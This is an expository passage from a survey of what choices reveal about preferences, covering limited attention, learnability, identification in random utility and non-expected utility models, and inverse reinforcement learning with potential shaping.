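People with perfectly consistent choices therefore reveal nothing about their preferences. Removing an option they did not pick never changes their choice, so every preference ordering fits. In the standard model, the same choices reveal the whole ordering, but only because that model assumes that people notice every option. It would be enough to assume that they notice at least two options on every menu. They would then notice both options in any pair, so their pairwise choices would reveal the ordering. Eye-tracking could also show which options a person looked at.

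The camera buyers' switch from A to B when C appears reveals only that they prefer B to C, which the specifications already suggest, and not whether they prefer A or B. The diner's choices likewise reveal only a preference for steak over frog's legs, and here the model may fit for the wrong reason. Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that people who decide rationally what to consider will satisfy the attention condition, but they note that this argument fails when the menu itself carries information, as it does when it includes frog's legs.

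With three options, no behaviour can refute the attention model. Only removing an option from the full menu can reveal a preference, and any preference revealed this way ranks the option picked from the full menu above the one removed, so the inferences can't conflict. With four options, they can. Suppose someone picks a from {a, b, c} but c from {a, c}, and picks b from {a, b, d} but d from {b, d}. The first change implies that they prefer a to b, and the second that they prefer b to a. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the model fits whenever the inferred preferences contain no such loop.

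### Describing every explanation that fits

An observer would like to know every pair of criteria that fits a person's choices, because the choices reveal only what all those pairs have in common. *Choice by Rejection* (Bhardwaj and Manocha, 2021) describes all the fitting pairs for a less strict form of shortlisting. The person rejects an option only if, by the first criterion, something on the menu beats it and it beats nothing on the menu. They then pick the best remaining option by the second criterion. The first criterion is transitive but may leave some options uncompared, while the second compares every pair of options.

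In Bhardwaj and Manocha's example, a university department is hiring. It first compares candidates' publications, where z beats x and x beats w, but y works in a different field and is not comparable with the others. Its overall ranking, from best to worst, is x, y, z, w. From x and y, the department picks x. When z also applies, x has the weakest publications among the comparable candidates, so the department rejects x and picks y. When w applies too, x is no longer the weakest and gets the job. The choice goes from x to y and back to x, which Weak WARP forbids. Bhardwaj and Manocha prove that, under their model, the choice between two options can switch at most twice in this way as the menu grows.

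They also establish lower and upper bounds on the first criterion. The lower bound consists of the comparisons that every explanation must include. Any transitive criterion between the bounds will work. Each one fixes some comparisons in the second criterion and leaves the rest free.

Suppose an observer sees the department's choice from every possible set of candidates. Adding z to x and y made the department stop choosing x, so z must beat x on the first criterion. Adding w made it choose x again, so x must beat w, and by transitivity z beats w. The observer may also assume that y beats w, because this changes no choice. But y cannot beat z, since y would then also beat x, and the department chooses x when only x and y apply. And x cannot beat y, since z would then also beat y, and the department chooses y when only y and z apply.

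This leaves exactly two possible first criteria, one with the extra comparison and one without. If the second criterion is an ordering, it must rank x above y and y above z, so only the place of w is open. Without the extra comparison, w must rank below y, which gives two orderings. With the extra comparison, the department rejects w whenever anyone else applies, so w can go in any of four places. Six explanations therefore fit, and x, y and z are ranked the same way in all of them.

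### How much does a model rule out?

Counting the choice functions that a model excludes is a crude measure of flexibility, because it treats a near miss like a complete failure. The economist Drew Fudenberg and several co-authors have proposed two measures, restrictiveness and completeness, that account for the size of the errors. To measure restrictiveness, they generate random artificial data, fit the model to them, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A model that can fit anything scores 0. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves on real data. For example, a standard version of cumulative prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities and weigh gains and losses differently, is about 95% complete on the prices that people put on lotteries. A high completeness score is more impressive if the model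 is also restrictive, since a model that can fit anything will fit real data too.

Choices among three options illustrate restrictiveness. For a choice function drawn at random from the 24 possible, we count the menus on which the best-fitting version of each model is wrong. The baseline is a prediction fixed in advance, which is wrong on an average of 2/3 + 3 × 1/2, or about 2.17, of the four menus.

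| Model | Choice functions allowed, out of 24 | Menus wrong on average | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 6 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Two-step shortlist | 12 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Choice by rejection | 18 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Limited attention | 24 | 0 | 0 |

With only three options, a single ordering gets at most one menu wrong, whatever the behaviour. The scores depend on how one draws the artificial data, and a model that scores low with three options may score higher with more. Limited attention, for example, scores 0 with three options but rules out some behaviour with four.

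### Learning to predict choices

A model is learnable if, whichever version of it is true, an observer can use a limited number of examples, fixed in advance, to predict most of a person's further choices with high probability. The new menus must come from the same source as the examples, but the observer need not know how that source selects them. Kalai (2003) proves in *Learnability and rationality of choice* that for people who choose by a single ordering of N options, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to N. The number of menus roughly doubles with each added option, so the observer can learn to predict nearly all choices after seeing a tiny fraction of them. If the person may switch between N − 1 orderings in any way, the choices seen so far don't help predict choices from other menus, and the model can't be learned.

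Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, connect learning with testing. They consider questionnaires in which each question offers two prospects whose payoffs depend on the state of the world. A theorist who wants her theory to pass could choose a questionnaire for which the theory is consistent with every possible set of answers, so the experiment could never refute it. The length of the longest such questionnaire is the theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed to learn it grows in proportion to that dimension.

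In expected utility, a person assigns one probability to each state and maximises the average payoff. The theory's VC dimension equals the number of states, so with ten states, any questionnaire with 11 questions could refute it. In Choquet expected utility, the weights that a person gives to events need not add up as probabilities do. Its VC dimension is more than 250 with ten states and more than 180,000 with 20. Both theories are learnable, but Choquet expected utility soon requires an impractical amount of data as the number of states grows.

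Max–min expected utility is not learnable if there are three or more states. In this theory, a cautious person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each prospect by the distribution that makes it look worst. With three states, each distribution is a point in a triangle, and the person's set is a convex region, meaning one without dents. Asking whether they prefer a prospect to a fixed sum amounts to asking whether the region lies entirely on one side of a line. Suppose we place any number of points around a circle inside the triangle and, for each point, draw a line separating it from the other points and the centre. For any selection of these points, the smallest convex region containing them and the centre crosses the lines for the selected points and no others. So for every possible set of answers to these questions, there is a region that fits, however many questions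 there are.

Max–min expected utility is testable, because a single choice of a prospect that pays less than the alternative in every state would refute it. But a testable theory can still be too flexible to learn, because the questions that could refute it may not be the ones asked.

A model can also be testable and learnable without being identified. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studies a small committee that chooses between pairs of options by majority vote, with each member voting by their own ordering. In some cases, an observer cannot predict any decision with certainty from past ones, but can predict approximately after seeing relatively few. The model is testable if there are enough options. With three members and 20 options, fewer than 1 in 100 of the conceivable patterns of decisions can arise. But even a complete record of decisions may not reveal the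 members' orderings. If two of the three members agree on everything, they always outvote the third, so an observer cannot learn the third member's values from the record.

The same applies to a person with several "selves". In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya prove that theories of multiple selves are fully falsifiable if the set of selves is fixed and finite and the rule for combining them meets certain conditions. One condition is that the person's ranking of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two. Even then, choices may not reveal what each self wants. The size of the group also matters for learning. In a working paper, Kalai (2001) conjectured that the combined choices of a large society are never learnable.

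### When growing data converge on the true preference

An observer has only finite data, so it matters whether estimates approach the true preference as the data grow. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give three main conditions under which they do when the person chooses between pairs. Two of these are that the questions must eventually involve options arbitrarily close to every possible option and compare every pair of the options used, and that the preferences the observer considers must be locally strict. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, some slight change to the two makes x strictly better, which rules out broad regions of indifference.

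Third, the set of possible preferences must be closed, so that a sequence of them cannot converge to something outside the set. Otherwise, an observer could fit every answer at each stage and still move towards concluding that the person is indifferent between all the options. If all three conditions hold, along with a technical condition on the set of options, any preferences that fit the growing data converge to the same limit. If the person chooses by a preference in the closed set, that preference is the limit.

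Max–min preferences meet these conditions, so well-spread questions will eventually reveal a max–min person's preference, even though the theory is not learnable. Learnability requires one number of questions that is enough for every such person and every way of drawing the questions, whereas convergence may be arbitrarily slow. Chambers and colleagues can guarantee a speed of convergence that holds for everyone only if the VC dimension is finite.

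Even when the person makes mistakes, the observer's estimate also converges to the true preference if the observer picks the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. This holds if the questions are drawn at random, cover the whole range, and almost never offer two options between which the person is indifferent. The observer does not need to know how often the person errs, or on which questions. *Recovering utility* (2023) likewise shows that an observer can recover preferences from many error-prone choices if the person always prefers more to less. Utilities are harder to recover. *Preference Identification* explains that the observer has to select carefully among the utilities that fit the data, because not all of them are guaranteed to converge.

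The result for mistakes relies on one assumption about behaviour: in every pair where the person has a preference, they are more likely to pick the better option than the worse one. If a bias leads someone to pick the worse option most of the time in some range of choices, the observer will mistake the bias for a preference, and more data will not correct the estimate.

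## If choices come from a mix of orderings, can the mix be recovered?

When someone uses several orderings, a single choice from a menu shows the result of only one of them. It is more informative to have people list every option they would accept, or to record how often they choose each option when offered the same menu repeatedly. Either kind of data makes a model with several orderings testable, even if the model has no rule for switching between them. The data may still not be enough to determine which orderings people have.

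### Listing every acceptable option

A set-valued choice function gives all the acceptable options on each menu. It is pseudo-rationalisable if, for some fixed set of orderings, an option is acceptable exactly when at least one ordering ranks it top on that menu. Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, points out that this is stricter than a rationalisation by multiple rationales, because whatever is best under some ordering must be chosen. A camera buyer who ranks A, B, C by rating and B, C, A by megapixels must therefore accept both A and B from the full menu, but only B from {B, C}.

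In 1981 Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski proved that a set-valued choice function is pseudo-rationalisable if and only if it meets two conditions, which Stewart (2020) sets out in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*. First, an option that is acceptable on a menu must stay acceptable when other options are removed, which is the consistency condition applied to sets. Second, removing rejected options from a menu must not make another rejected option acceptable.

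Together, the conditions are equivalent to a property called path independence, as Alva and Doğan (2021) prove in *Choice and Market Design*. Suppose a committee splits a pile of applications in two, shortlists the acceptable ones in each half, and then picks the acceptable ones from the combined shortlist. Path independence means that, however the committee splits the pile, it gets the same result as if it had considered the whole pile at once. Under the conditions, an application that is acceptable in the whole pile is also acceptable in its half, so it reaches the shortlist. Shortlisting therefore discards only applications that the committee would have rejected from the whole pile, and discarding those doesn't affect which of the others it picks.

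The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the orderings as different ways of evaluating the options. The person has not ruled out any of these ways, because they have not resolved a conflict between their values. Levi called an option E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one combination of probabilities and utilities that the person considers permissible.

For example, suppose someone scores jobs from 0 to 10 for pay and for public benefit, but has not decided how to weigh the two. Job a scores 10 for pay and 0 for benefit, job c scores 0 and 10, and job b scores 4 and 4. Job b beats a if benefit gets more than 60% of the weight, and beats c if pay gets more than 60%, so b is acceptable when offered with only one of the others. But b is never acceptable when all three are offered, because either a or c scores at least 5 under any weighting, while b scores 4. No single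 ranking of the jobs, even one with ties, can produce this pattern.

Stewart generalises the model by dropping the requirement that each criterion rank every pair of options. A criterion may leave some options uncompared, as long as its comparisons never form a cycle, and it accepts every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Suppose that a beats c and c beats b on one criterion, a beats b and b beats c on the other, and neither criterion makes any other comparison. A person who accepts whatever passes either criterion accepts only a from the full menu, but accepts both options from any pair. Removing the rejected c therefore makes b acceptable, which the Aizerman–Malishevski theorem rules out in the original model.

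Stewart proves that such criteria can explain a choice function if and only if the function satisfies the consistency condition and a second condition, weak γ. Under weak γ, if an option is the only acceptable one on one menu and is acceptable on another, it must be acceptable on the two menus combined. With three options, there are 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 189 set-valued choice functions, and every version of the model rules out most of them.

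| Explanation | Set-valued choice functions allowed, out of 189 |
|---|---|
| One ordering without ties | 6 |
| One ordering, ties allowed | 13 |
| A fixed set of orderings | 22 |
| One criterion that may leave options uncompared | 25 |
| A fixed set of such criteria | 37 |

### Different sets that accept the same options

The model is testable, but the choices may not determine the set of orderings. For example, the orderings abc and cba together make a and c acceptable from the full menu, and both options acceptable from every pair. Adding acb, cab or both changes nothing, because every option they rank top in a menu was already acceptable there. Any set that explains these choices must include abc, the only one of these four orderings that ranks b above c, and cba, the only one that ranks b above a. The other two are optional, so four sets of orderings fit the choices.

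A job-seeker who judges jobs either purely by pay or purely by public benefit has only the orderings abc and cba. One who would allow any weighting of the two has all four orderings. Both accept exactly the same jobs from every menu, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their choices.

The choices do identify the largest set of orderings that fits, which contains every ordering whose top option from any menu is acceptable. Danilov and Koshevoy, in *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, show that a path-independent choice function can be reconstructed from the orderings compatible with it. But this set can be very large. Kopylov extends the example to N options, with one ordering the reverse of the other, and finds that the largest set has 2ᴺ⁻¹ orderings. For ten options, that is 512 orderings, although two are enough to account for the choices.

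An observer might instead prefer the smallest set of orderings that explains the choices. Kopylov proves that at least 95% of the choice functions that two orderings can explain are explained by only one pair, and that this share approaches 100% as the number of options grows. The observer can find the pair from menus of at most three options. When the smallest set has three or more orderings, however, it is rarely unique. The smallest set may still be wrong, as it would be for the job-seeker who is open to compromise.

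People seldom list everything they would accept, so Kopylov suggests counting an option as acceptable if people choose it more often than some threshold. Suppose people choose a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10% from a menu of all three, and choose c over d 90% of the time. With a threshold of 20%, the smallest set of orderings that explains these choices is acdb and bcda. This method tolerates small errors in the frequencies, but it ignores that a is twice as popular as b.

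### The random utility model

The random utility model, which Block and Marschak introduced in 1959, assigns a probability to each ordering. How often people choose an option from a menu is the total probability of the orderings that rank it above everything else on that menu. The probabilities can describe a population in which each person has a fixed ordering, or one person whose ordering varies between occasions.

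This model is testable too. Under it, adding an option to a menu can never make people choose an existing option more often, since an existing option that ranks top on the larger menu also ranks top on the smaller one. B's share of camera buyers rose when C was added, so no mix of orderings can explain the reported shares if they are accurate.

With three options, the observer can recover the whole mix from the choice frequencies. For example, abc (a first, then b, then c) is the only ordering under which b wins from {b, c} but not from {a, b, c}. If people choose b from the pair 70% of the time and from all three 45% of the time, then 25% of them must have this ordering. The observer can work out the shares of the other five orderings in the same way.

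With four options, the observer has too few choice frequencies to recover the mix. A menu of m options gives m − 1 independent frequencies, because the last one follows from the others. The six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four therefore give 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 independent frequencies. But there are 24 orderings, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the observer has to recover 23 numbers.

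| Options | Independent frequencies | Independent probabilities to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 49 | 119 |
| 10 | 4,097 | 3,628,799 |

### Two populations with the same choices

Peter Fishburn published the standard example of this failure in 1998. In one population, half the people have the ordering abcd and half have badc. In another, half have abdc and half have bacd. In both populations, half the people choose a and half choose b from any menu that contains both. If a menu contains only one of them, everyone chooses it. Half choose c and half choose d from {c, d}. The two populations therefore produce the same frequencies on every menu, although they have no ordering in common.

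We can't tell from the frequencies whether people who favour a over b also favour c over d. The share who do is 100% in the first population and 0% in the second. Any blend of the two populations fits the frequencies equally well, so the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. The frequencies therefore can't be used to predict a person's choice between c and d from their preference for a over b.

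The frequencies can be more informative when opinion is less evenly divided. If 90% of people favour a over b and 80% favour c over d, then between 70% and 80% must hold both opinions. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, describe the problem as recovering a joint distribution from its marginals. The observer knows how common each opinion is but not how common each combination of opinions is.

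They also prove that the ambiguity has only one source, the one in Fishburn's example. If two orderings have the same options in their top few places, exchanging their lower parts changes no frequencies, because each option is as likely as before to rank below any particular set of others. A finite sequence of such exchanges connects any two mixes that produce the same frequencies.

Sometimes it takes more than one exchange to turn one mix into another with the same frequencies. In an example from Caradonna and Turansick, an equal mix of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe produces the same frequencies as an equal mix of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. Exchanging the last four places of abcdef and baefcd gives abefcd and bacdef. Then exchanging the last two places of bacdef and cdbafe gives bacdfe and cdbaef, which completes the second mix.

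Fishburn's example is no longer ambiguous if the same people choose from both {a, b} and {c, d} and the observer records each person's two answers as a pair, because the observer can then see which preferences occur in the same people. With only separate frequencies, the observer has to rule out some mixes by assumption or hope that the data fit only one.

### When is there only one mix?

Some data do have a unique explanation. Turansick (2021) shows how to recognise them in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* by drawing each ordering as a path. Each path starts with the full set of options and removes the best remaining option at each step until none are left. The choice frequencies determine how much probability flows along each step. In Fishburn's example, half the flow reaches {c, d} by removing a and then b, and half by removing b and then a. Half then leaves by removing c and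 half by removing d. The data don't determine which incoming path continues along which outgoing path.

Turansick proves that the mix is unique exactly when no two paths with positive flow join and later separate in this way. Equivalently, no two orderings in the mix have the same options in their top few places but rank both those options and the rest differently. An observer who has found one mix that fits can check this condition without searching for others. It is enough to check the orderings of every set of four options.

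Data from a diverse population fail the test, because if every ordering of four or more options has positive probability, other mixes always fit the data equally well. This applies to the logit model, the most common random utility model in practice, which gives each option a weight and sets its frequency to its share of the total weight on the menu. Suppose four options are equally popular on every menu. Under logit, all 24 orderings are equally common, but removing abdc and bacd and doubling the shares of abcd and badc gives the same frequencies. The frequencies identify logit's weights if logit is true, but without that assumption they do not identify the mix.

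Turansick also proves that the data determine which orderings are present only when they determine the whole mix. An observer who wants to know only which types of people exist, and not how common each type is, therefore faces the same difficulty.

Another approach is to restrict beforehand which orderings people may have. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, show that the frequencies can identify every mix of the permitted orderings of n options only if there are at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 of those orderings. For four options the limit is 18 of the 24 orderings, because the shares of 18 orderings sum to one and so leave 17 unknowns, the same as the number of independent frequencies. For five options the limit is 50 of 120, and for nine, the observer must exclude more than 99.5% of the orderings. Some sets within the limit still can't be identified, including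 Fishburn's four orderings.

*Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) introduces a well-known restriction of a different kind. The observer must know an order of the options in advance, such as political candidates from left to right. It must also be possible to line up the population's orderings so that, from one end to the other, the preference between any two candidates switches at most once, and always towards the candidate further to the right. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that at most one such mix fits the data. The mix can contain at most seven orderings of four options, or 46 of ten.

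Turansick shows that in Fishburn's example, the mix an observer recovers depends on the order they assume for the options. Under the order a, b, c, d, only the mix of abcd and badc is single-crossing, while under a, b, d, c, only the mix of abdc and bacd is. Both assumptions fit the frequencies perfectly, so an observer who gets the order of c and d wrong will recover the wrong mix and see no sign of the error.

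### Why lotteries help

If everyone maximises expected utility, the mix is again unique, however many types of people there are. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, study choices between lotteries in such a population, whose members differ in their attitudes to risk. The choice frequencies completely determine the distribution of those attitudes.

Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for money prizes. Suppose the prizes are $0, $30, $60 and $100. We can set the utility of $0 to 0 and of $100 to 1 without loss of generality. Each person then has two unknown utilities, u for $30 and v for $60. The observer wants the joint distribution of u and v, which includes whether people with a high u also tend to have a high v.

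An observer can start with a lottery p that gives every prize some chance, then make a second lottery by adding small amounts, in the proportions r, s and −t, to the chances of $30, $60 and $100. The chance of $0 is adjusted to keep the total at 1. The change in expected utility is proportional to ru + sv − t, so a person prefers p exactly when ru + sv < t, and the frequency with which people choose p is the share for whom this holds. By varying t, the observer learns the whole distribution of ru + sv for any r and s.

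According to the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all these weighted sums determine the joint distribution of u and v. For example, u + v varies more across people if those with a high u also have a high v than if they have a low v, so its distribution helps show how u and v are related. Fishburn's options don't allow a comparable question, because no menu combines the choice between a and b with the choice between c and d.

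The conclusion depends on everyone maximising expected utility, and choice frequencies consistent with that assumption do not prove it. In an earlier paper, *Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2020) constructs a population that produces such frequencies even though nobody in it maximises expected utility. Each lottery over three prizes is a point in a triangle. When the population chooses from three lotteries p, q and r, the frequency of p is ½(1 − α/180), where α is the angle at p, in degrees, in the triangle with corners p, q and r. A population of expected-utility maximisers whose preferences point equally often in every direction produces the same frequencies.

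### Does a more flexible model of risk lose uniqueness?

Expected utility theory does not accurately describe many people's choices. In the Allais paradox, for instance, people give more weight to a guaranteed prize than the theory allows. Lin (2026) therefore examines whether the distribution of preferences can still be identified when the model allows such behaviour. Lin assumes throughout that everyone prefers a better chance of a larger prize.

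The paper covers betweenness preferences, under which a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any blend of the two. For three prizes, the lotteries a person considers equally good therefore lie on straight lines in the triangle. The slopes of these lines may differ, whereas under expected utility the lines are parallel.

Because the lines are straight, the observer can still use the Cramér–Wold argument near any single lottery to find how common each slope is there. This is enough under expected utility, because each person has the same slope everywhere. In other models, a person's slope can differ between lotteries, so the observer must also work out which slopes belong to the same person. This is Fishburn's problem again, and whether the observer can solve it depends on how the model connects one person's slopes.

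Faruk Gul's 1991 model of disappointment aversion connects them closely. A person compares each prize with the value of the whole lottery and gives less weight to the prizes that exceed it. One number, β, measures how strongly they do this. If β is 0, the person maximises expected utility, so an even chance of the best prize (utility 1) or the worst (utility 0) is worth 1/2. If β is 1, the same lottery is worth 1/3.

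Lin proves that the frequencies identify the joint distribution of β and the utilities. With three prizes, consider lotteries that give the best prize with probability a and the middle prize otherwise. If u is the utility of the middle prize, a simple transformation of the person's slope equals

a × u/(1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 + β)u/(1 − u).

This is a weighted average of two numbers that describe the person, and changing a changes the weights. The observer therefore learns the distribution of every weighted average of the two numbers. Since both numbers are positive, these distributions determine their joint distribution. The first number gives u, and the ratio of the second to the first gives 1 + β. The extra parameter makes the model more realistic without preventing identification.

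In the wider class of betweenness preferences, different mixes of orderings can produce the same choice frequencies. Lin's example starts from weighted expected utility, in which a person multiplies each prize's probability by a personal weight before averaging. Half the population gives the middle prize a weight of ½, and the other half gives it a weight of 2. Everyone gives the middle prize a utility of ½ and the other two prizes a weight of 1. The two groups then agree on which lotteries are better than the middle prize and which are worse, but rank the lotteries within each category differently. As in Fishburn's example, exchanging the lower parts of their rankings leaves every frequency unchanged.

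Two questions show how different the resulting populations are. The first question offers either a 60% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, or a 20% chance of $100 and otherwise $50. The second offers either a 40% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, or an 80% chance of $50 and otherwise nothing. In both populations, half the people choose the first option in each question.

| Population | Half of the people choose | The other half choose |
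|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | mostly $50, then the gamble | the gamble, then mostly $50 |
| After the exchange | mostly $50 both times | the gamble both times |

After the exchange, the population seems to consist of cautious people and gamblers, whereas before it nobody is consistently either. We can't tell from the frequencies which description is right.

The preferences after the exchange no longer fit weighted expected utility, so the example does not show that this model itself is unidentified. Under weighted expected utility, a person's indifference lines are either parallel or all meet at one point outside the triangle. After the exchange, the lines for good lotteries meet at one point and those for bad lotteries meet at another.

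With three prizes, the frequencies do identify a population of weighted-utility maximisers. Each person is described by two numbers, the slope of their indifference line at the worst prize and the slope at the best. At a lottery that gives the best prize with probability λ and otherwise the worst, the slope is a weighted average of these two, with weight λ on the slope at the best prize and 1 − λ on the slope at the worst. The observer again learns the distribution of every such average, which determines the joint distribution of the two slopes.

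The argument fails with four prizes. The indifference lines become planes, and describing the tilt of a plane takes two numbers, so each person has two numbers at the best prize and two at the worst. Changing λ changes the weights in both averages together, so the observer never sees one number averaged with most of the weight on the best prize while the other is averaged with most of the weight on the worst. Lotteries that include the middle prizes do not provide this combination either.

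Lin proves this by constructing a second population. Lin starts from a smooth distribution of the four numbers and makes some combinations slightly more common and others slightly less common, in a pattern whose effects cancel out at every lottery. The new population differs from the original but chooses each lottery from each menu just as often as the original does. The same construction works for any larger number of prizes. In 2020, Lin had suggested weighted utility to economists who want a richer model without losing identification, but gave a formal argument only for three prizes.

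The number of parameters does not explain these results. Disappointment aversion and weighted expected utility with three prizes each add one parameter to expected utility. Lin's proof for disappointment aversion also leaves much of the data unused, so further parameters might be recoverable too. Jay Lu has shown that choice frequencies can identify the distribution of max–min expected utility preferences, although describing one such person may take infinitely many numbers. In his setting, the menus include lotteries over uncertain prospects, and everyone maximises expected utility when evaluating those lotteries. A more flexible model therefore does not always make the mix harder to recover. Whether it does depends on whether some available choice connects the parts of a person's preferences that the model allows to vary separately.

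For weighted utility with three prizes, Lin's earlier paper shows that the mix can be recovered by observing how the same people choose from three pairs of lotteries, even without assuming that everyone prefers better chances of larger prizes. The observer needs the joint frequencies of their answers, which separate surveys of different people do not provide.

### Different tastes or difficult comparisons?

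All these results assume that each choice is the best option under some ordering. But people may also choose inconsistently because two options are hard to compare. If 60% of choices favour A over B, 60% of people may always prefer A, or everyone may choose A with probability 0.6. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) develops a test that can sometimes tell these explanations apart.

In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone placed the snacks on the same scale, and chose more consistently the further apart two snacks were, they should have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. One explanation is that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit.

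Differences in taste explain the frequencies equally well. Si gives a population in which everyone has a fixed ordering and never makes a mistake:

| Ordering, from best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Some patterns fit only one of the explanations. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. If everyone had a fixed ordering, at least 80% of people would prefer A to B and B to C, so A would beat C at least 80% of the time. Si proves that the pattern is still impossible if people choose with some randomness, as long as the randomness depends only on how far apart the options are on each person's own scale. A single person who finds A and C especially hard to compare could produce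 it.

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If everyone has the same ranking and chooses the better option at least half the time, difficult comparisons cannot explain this cycle. But three equally large groups with the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce exactly these rates.

Si applies the test to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both cases, differences between people explain more of the data than difficult comparisons do, while also ruling out more randomly generated data. Differences in taste are therefore the better explanation of these frequencies, though some people may still have found the comparisons difficult.

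If tastes differ, the 39% of choices that favoured Fruit Snacks over KitKat came from people who like Fruit Snacks better. If everyone prefers KitKat but finds the comparison hard, those choices were mistakes. Repeated choices by the same person over every pair would help distinguish these explanations, but as Si notes, researchers can rarely collect enough of them.

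## What does behaviour reveal if we assume how rational the person is?

Researchers often cannot tell from choice frequencies whether people have different tastes or make mistakes, so many assume in advance how rational people are. Inverse reinforcement learning usually makes this assumption. It also deals with decisions that affect later ones, where a person may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. Even an observer who knows exactly how rational the person is can find it hard to tell which.

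### Decisions that affect tomorrow

Suppose an employee decides every afternoon whether to stay late at work or go home. If she stays late, she is tired the next day, and if she goes home, she is rested. Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which has states (rested and tired), actions (staying late and going home) and dynamics, the probabilities of each next state after each action. A reward function scores every action in every state. The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts 90% as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts 81% as much. The employee's policy is the probability that she takes each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy.

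Suppose γ is 0.9, she gains 10 points for staying late, and she loses 10 points on any day she is tired, whatever she does that day. If she stays late, she gains 10 points today and loses 10 tomorrow, which counts as 9 today. Staying late is therefore worth 1 point more than going home, whether she is rested or tired.

How often she stays late depends on how rational she is. Most work in the field uses one of three behavioural models, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows.

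| Model | How the person chooses | How often the employee stays late |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Always takes an action with the highest value | Always |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value assumes the best choices from then on | 73%, if β = 1 |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximises total reward plus α times a bonus for acting randomly | 73%, if α = 1 |

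The two noisy models give the same result for the employee, but not in every case. Suppose one door leads to a room with one exit, another door leads to a room with two, and all three routes out are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each door half the time, so they take the route through the one-exit room twice as often as either of the others. Under maximum causal entropy, and without discounting, the person takes all three routes equally often, because the room with two exits allows more randomness.

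Economists also arrive at the maximum causal entropy formula, but they start from dynamic discrete choice models. These models assume that the person always picks the best action, but that influences the observer cannot see change how appealing each action is from day to day. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, these models predict the same behaviour as the maximum causal entropy model. The employee who goes home on 27% of days may therefore be acting at random or may have a good reason each time, and researchers call her choices soft-optimal in both cases.

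### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose instead that the employee does not mind being tired and that staying late earns her only 1 point. Staying late is again worth 1 point more than going home, so each model predicts the same policy as before. An observer cannot tell from her choices whether she is making a large sacrifice for work she loves or only mildly likes it.

A method known as potential shaping turns one of these reward functions into the other. Choose any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s. Then change the reward for action a in state s from r(s, a) to

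r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (average Φ of the next state).

Setting Φ to 0 for rested and 10 for tired turns the employee's first reward function into her second. This adds 10 points to both actions when she is tired, which cancels the cost of tiredness. Staying late leads to being tired, so it also loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 of its original 10 points, leaving 1.

Potential shaping never changes the policy, because it adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, and all three models depend only on differences in value between actions. The change to today's reward subtracts γ times the potential of tomorrow's state, and the change to tomorrow's reward adds that potential back, discounted by γ. These terms cancel, leaving only the potential of today's state, which is the same whatever the person does.

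If choice is soft-optimal, rewards depend only on states and actions, and the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the noise level α, then the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping. With α set to 1, the logarithm of an action's probability equals the action's value minus a number V(s) that depends only on the state. If two reward functions produce the same policy, the values they give to each action in a state must therefore differ by the same amount, Φ(s), and so must their V(s). An action's reward is its value minus γ times the average V of the next state, so the two rewards differ by Φ(s) minus γ times the average Φ of the next state, which is potential shaping.

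Kang traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it from finite problems to general sets of states and actions, such as the continuous positions of a robot arm.

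Counting also shows that the policy leaves two numbers undetermined, which are the two potentials. The employee's policy consists of two numbers, her probabilities of staying late when rested and when tired, but her reward function consists of four. The log-frequency reward, which scores each action by the logarithm of how often she takes it, is one member of the family and equals her second reward function minus 1.31 points everywhere.

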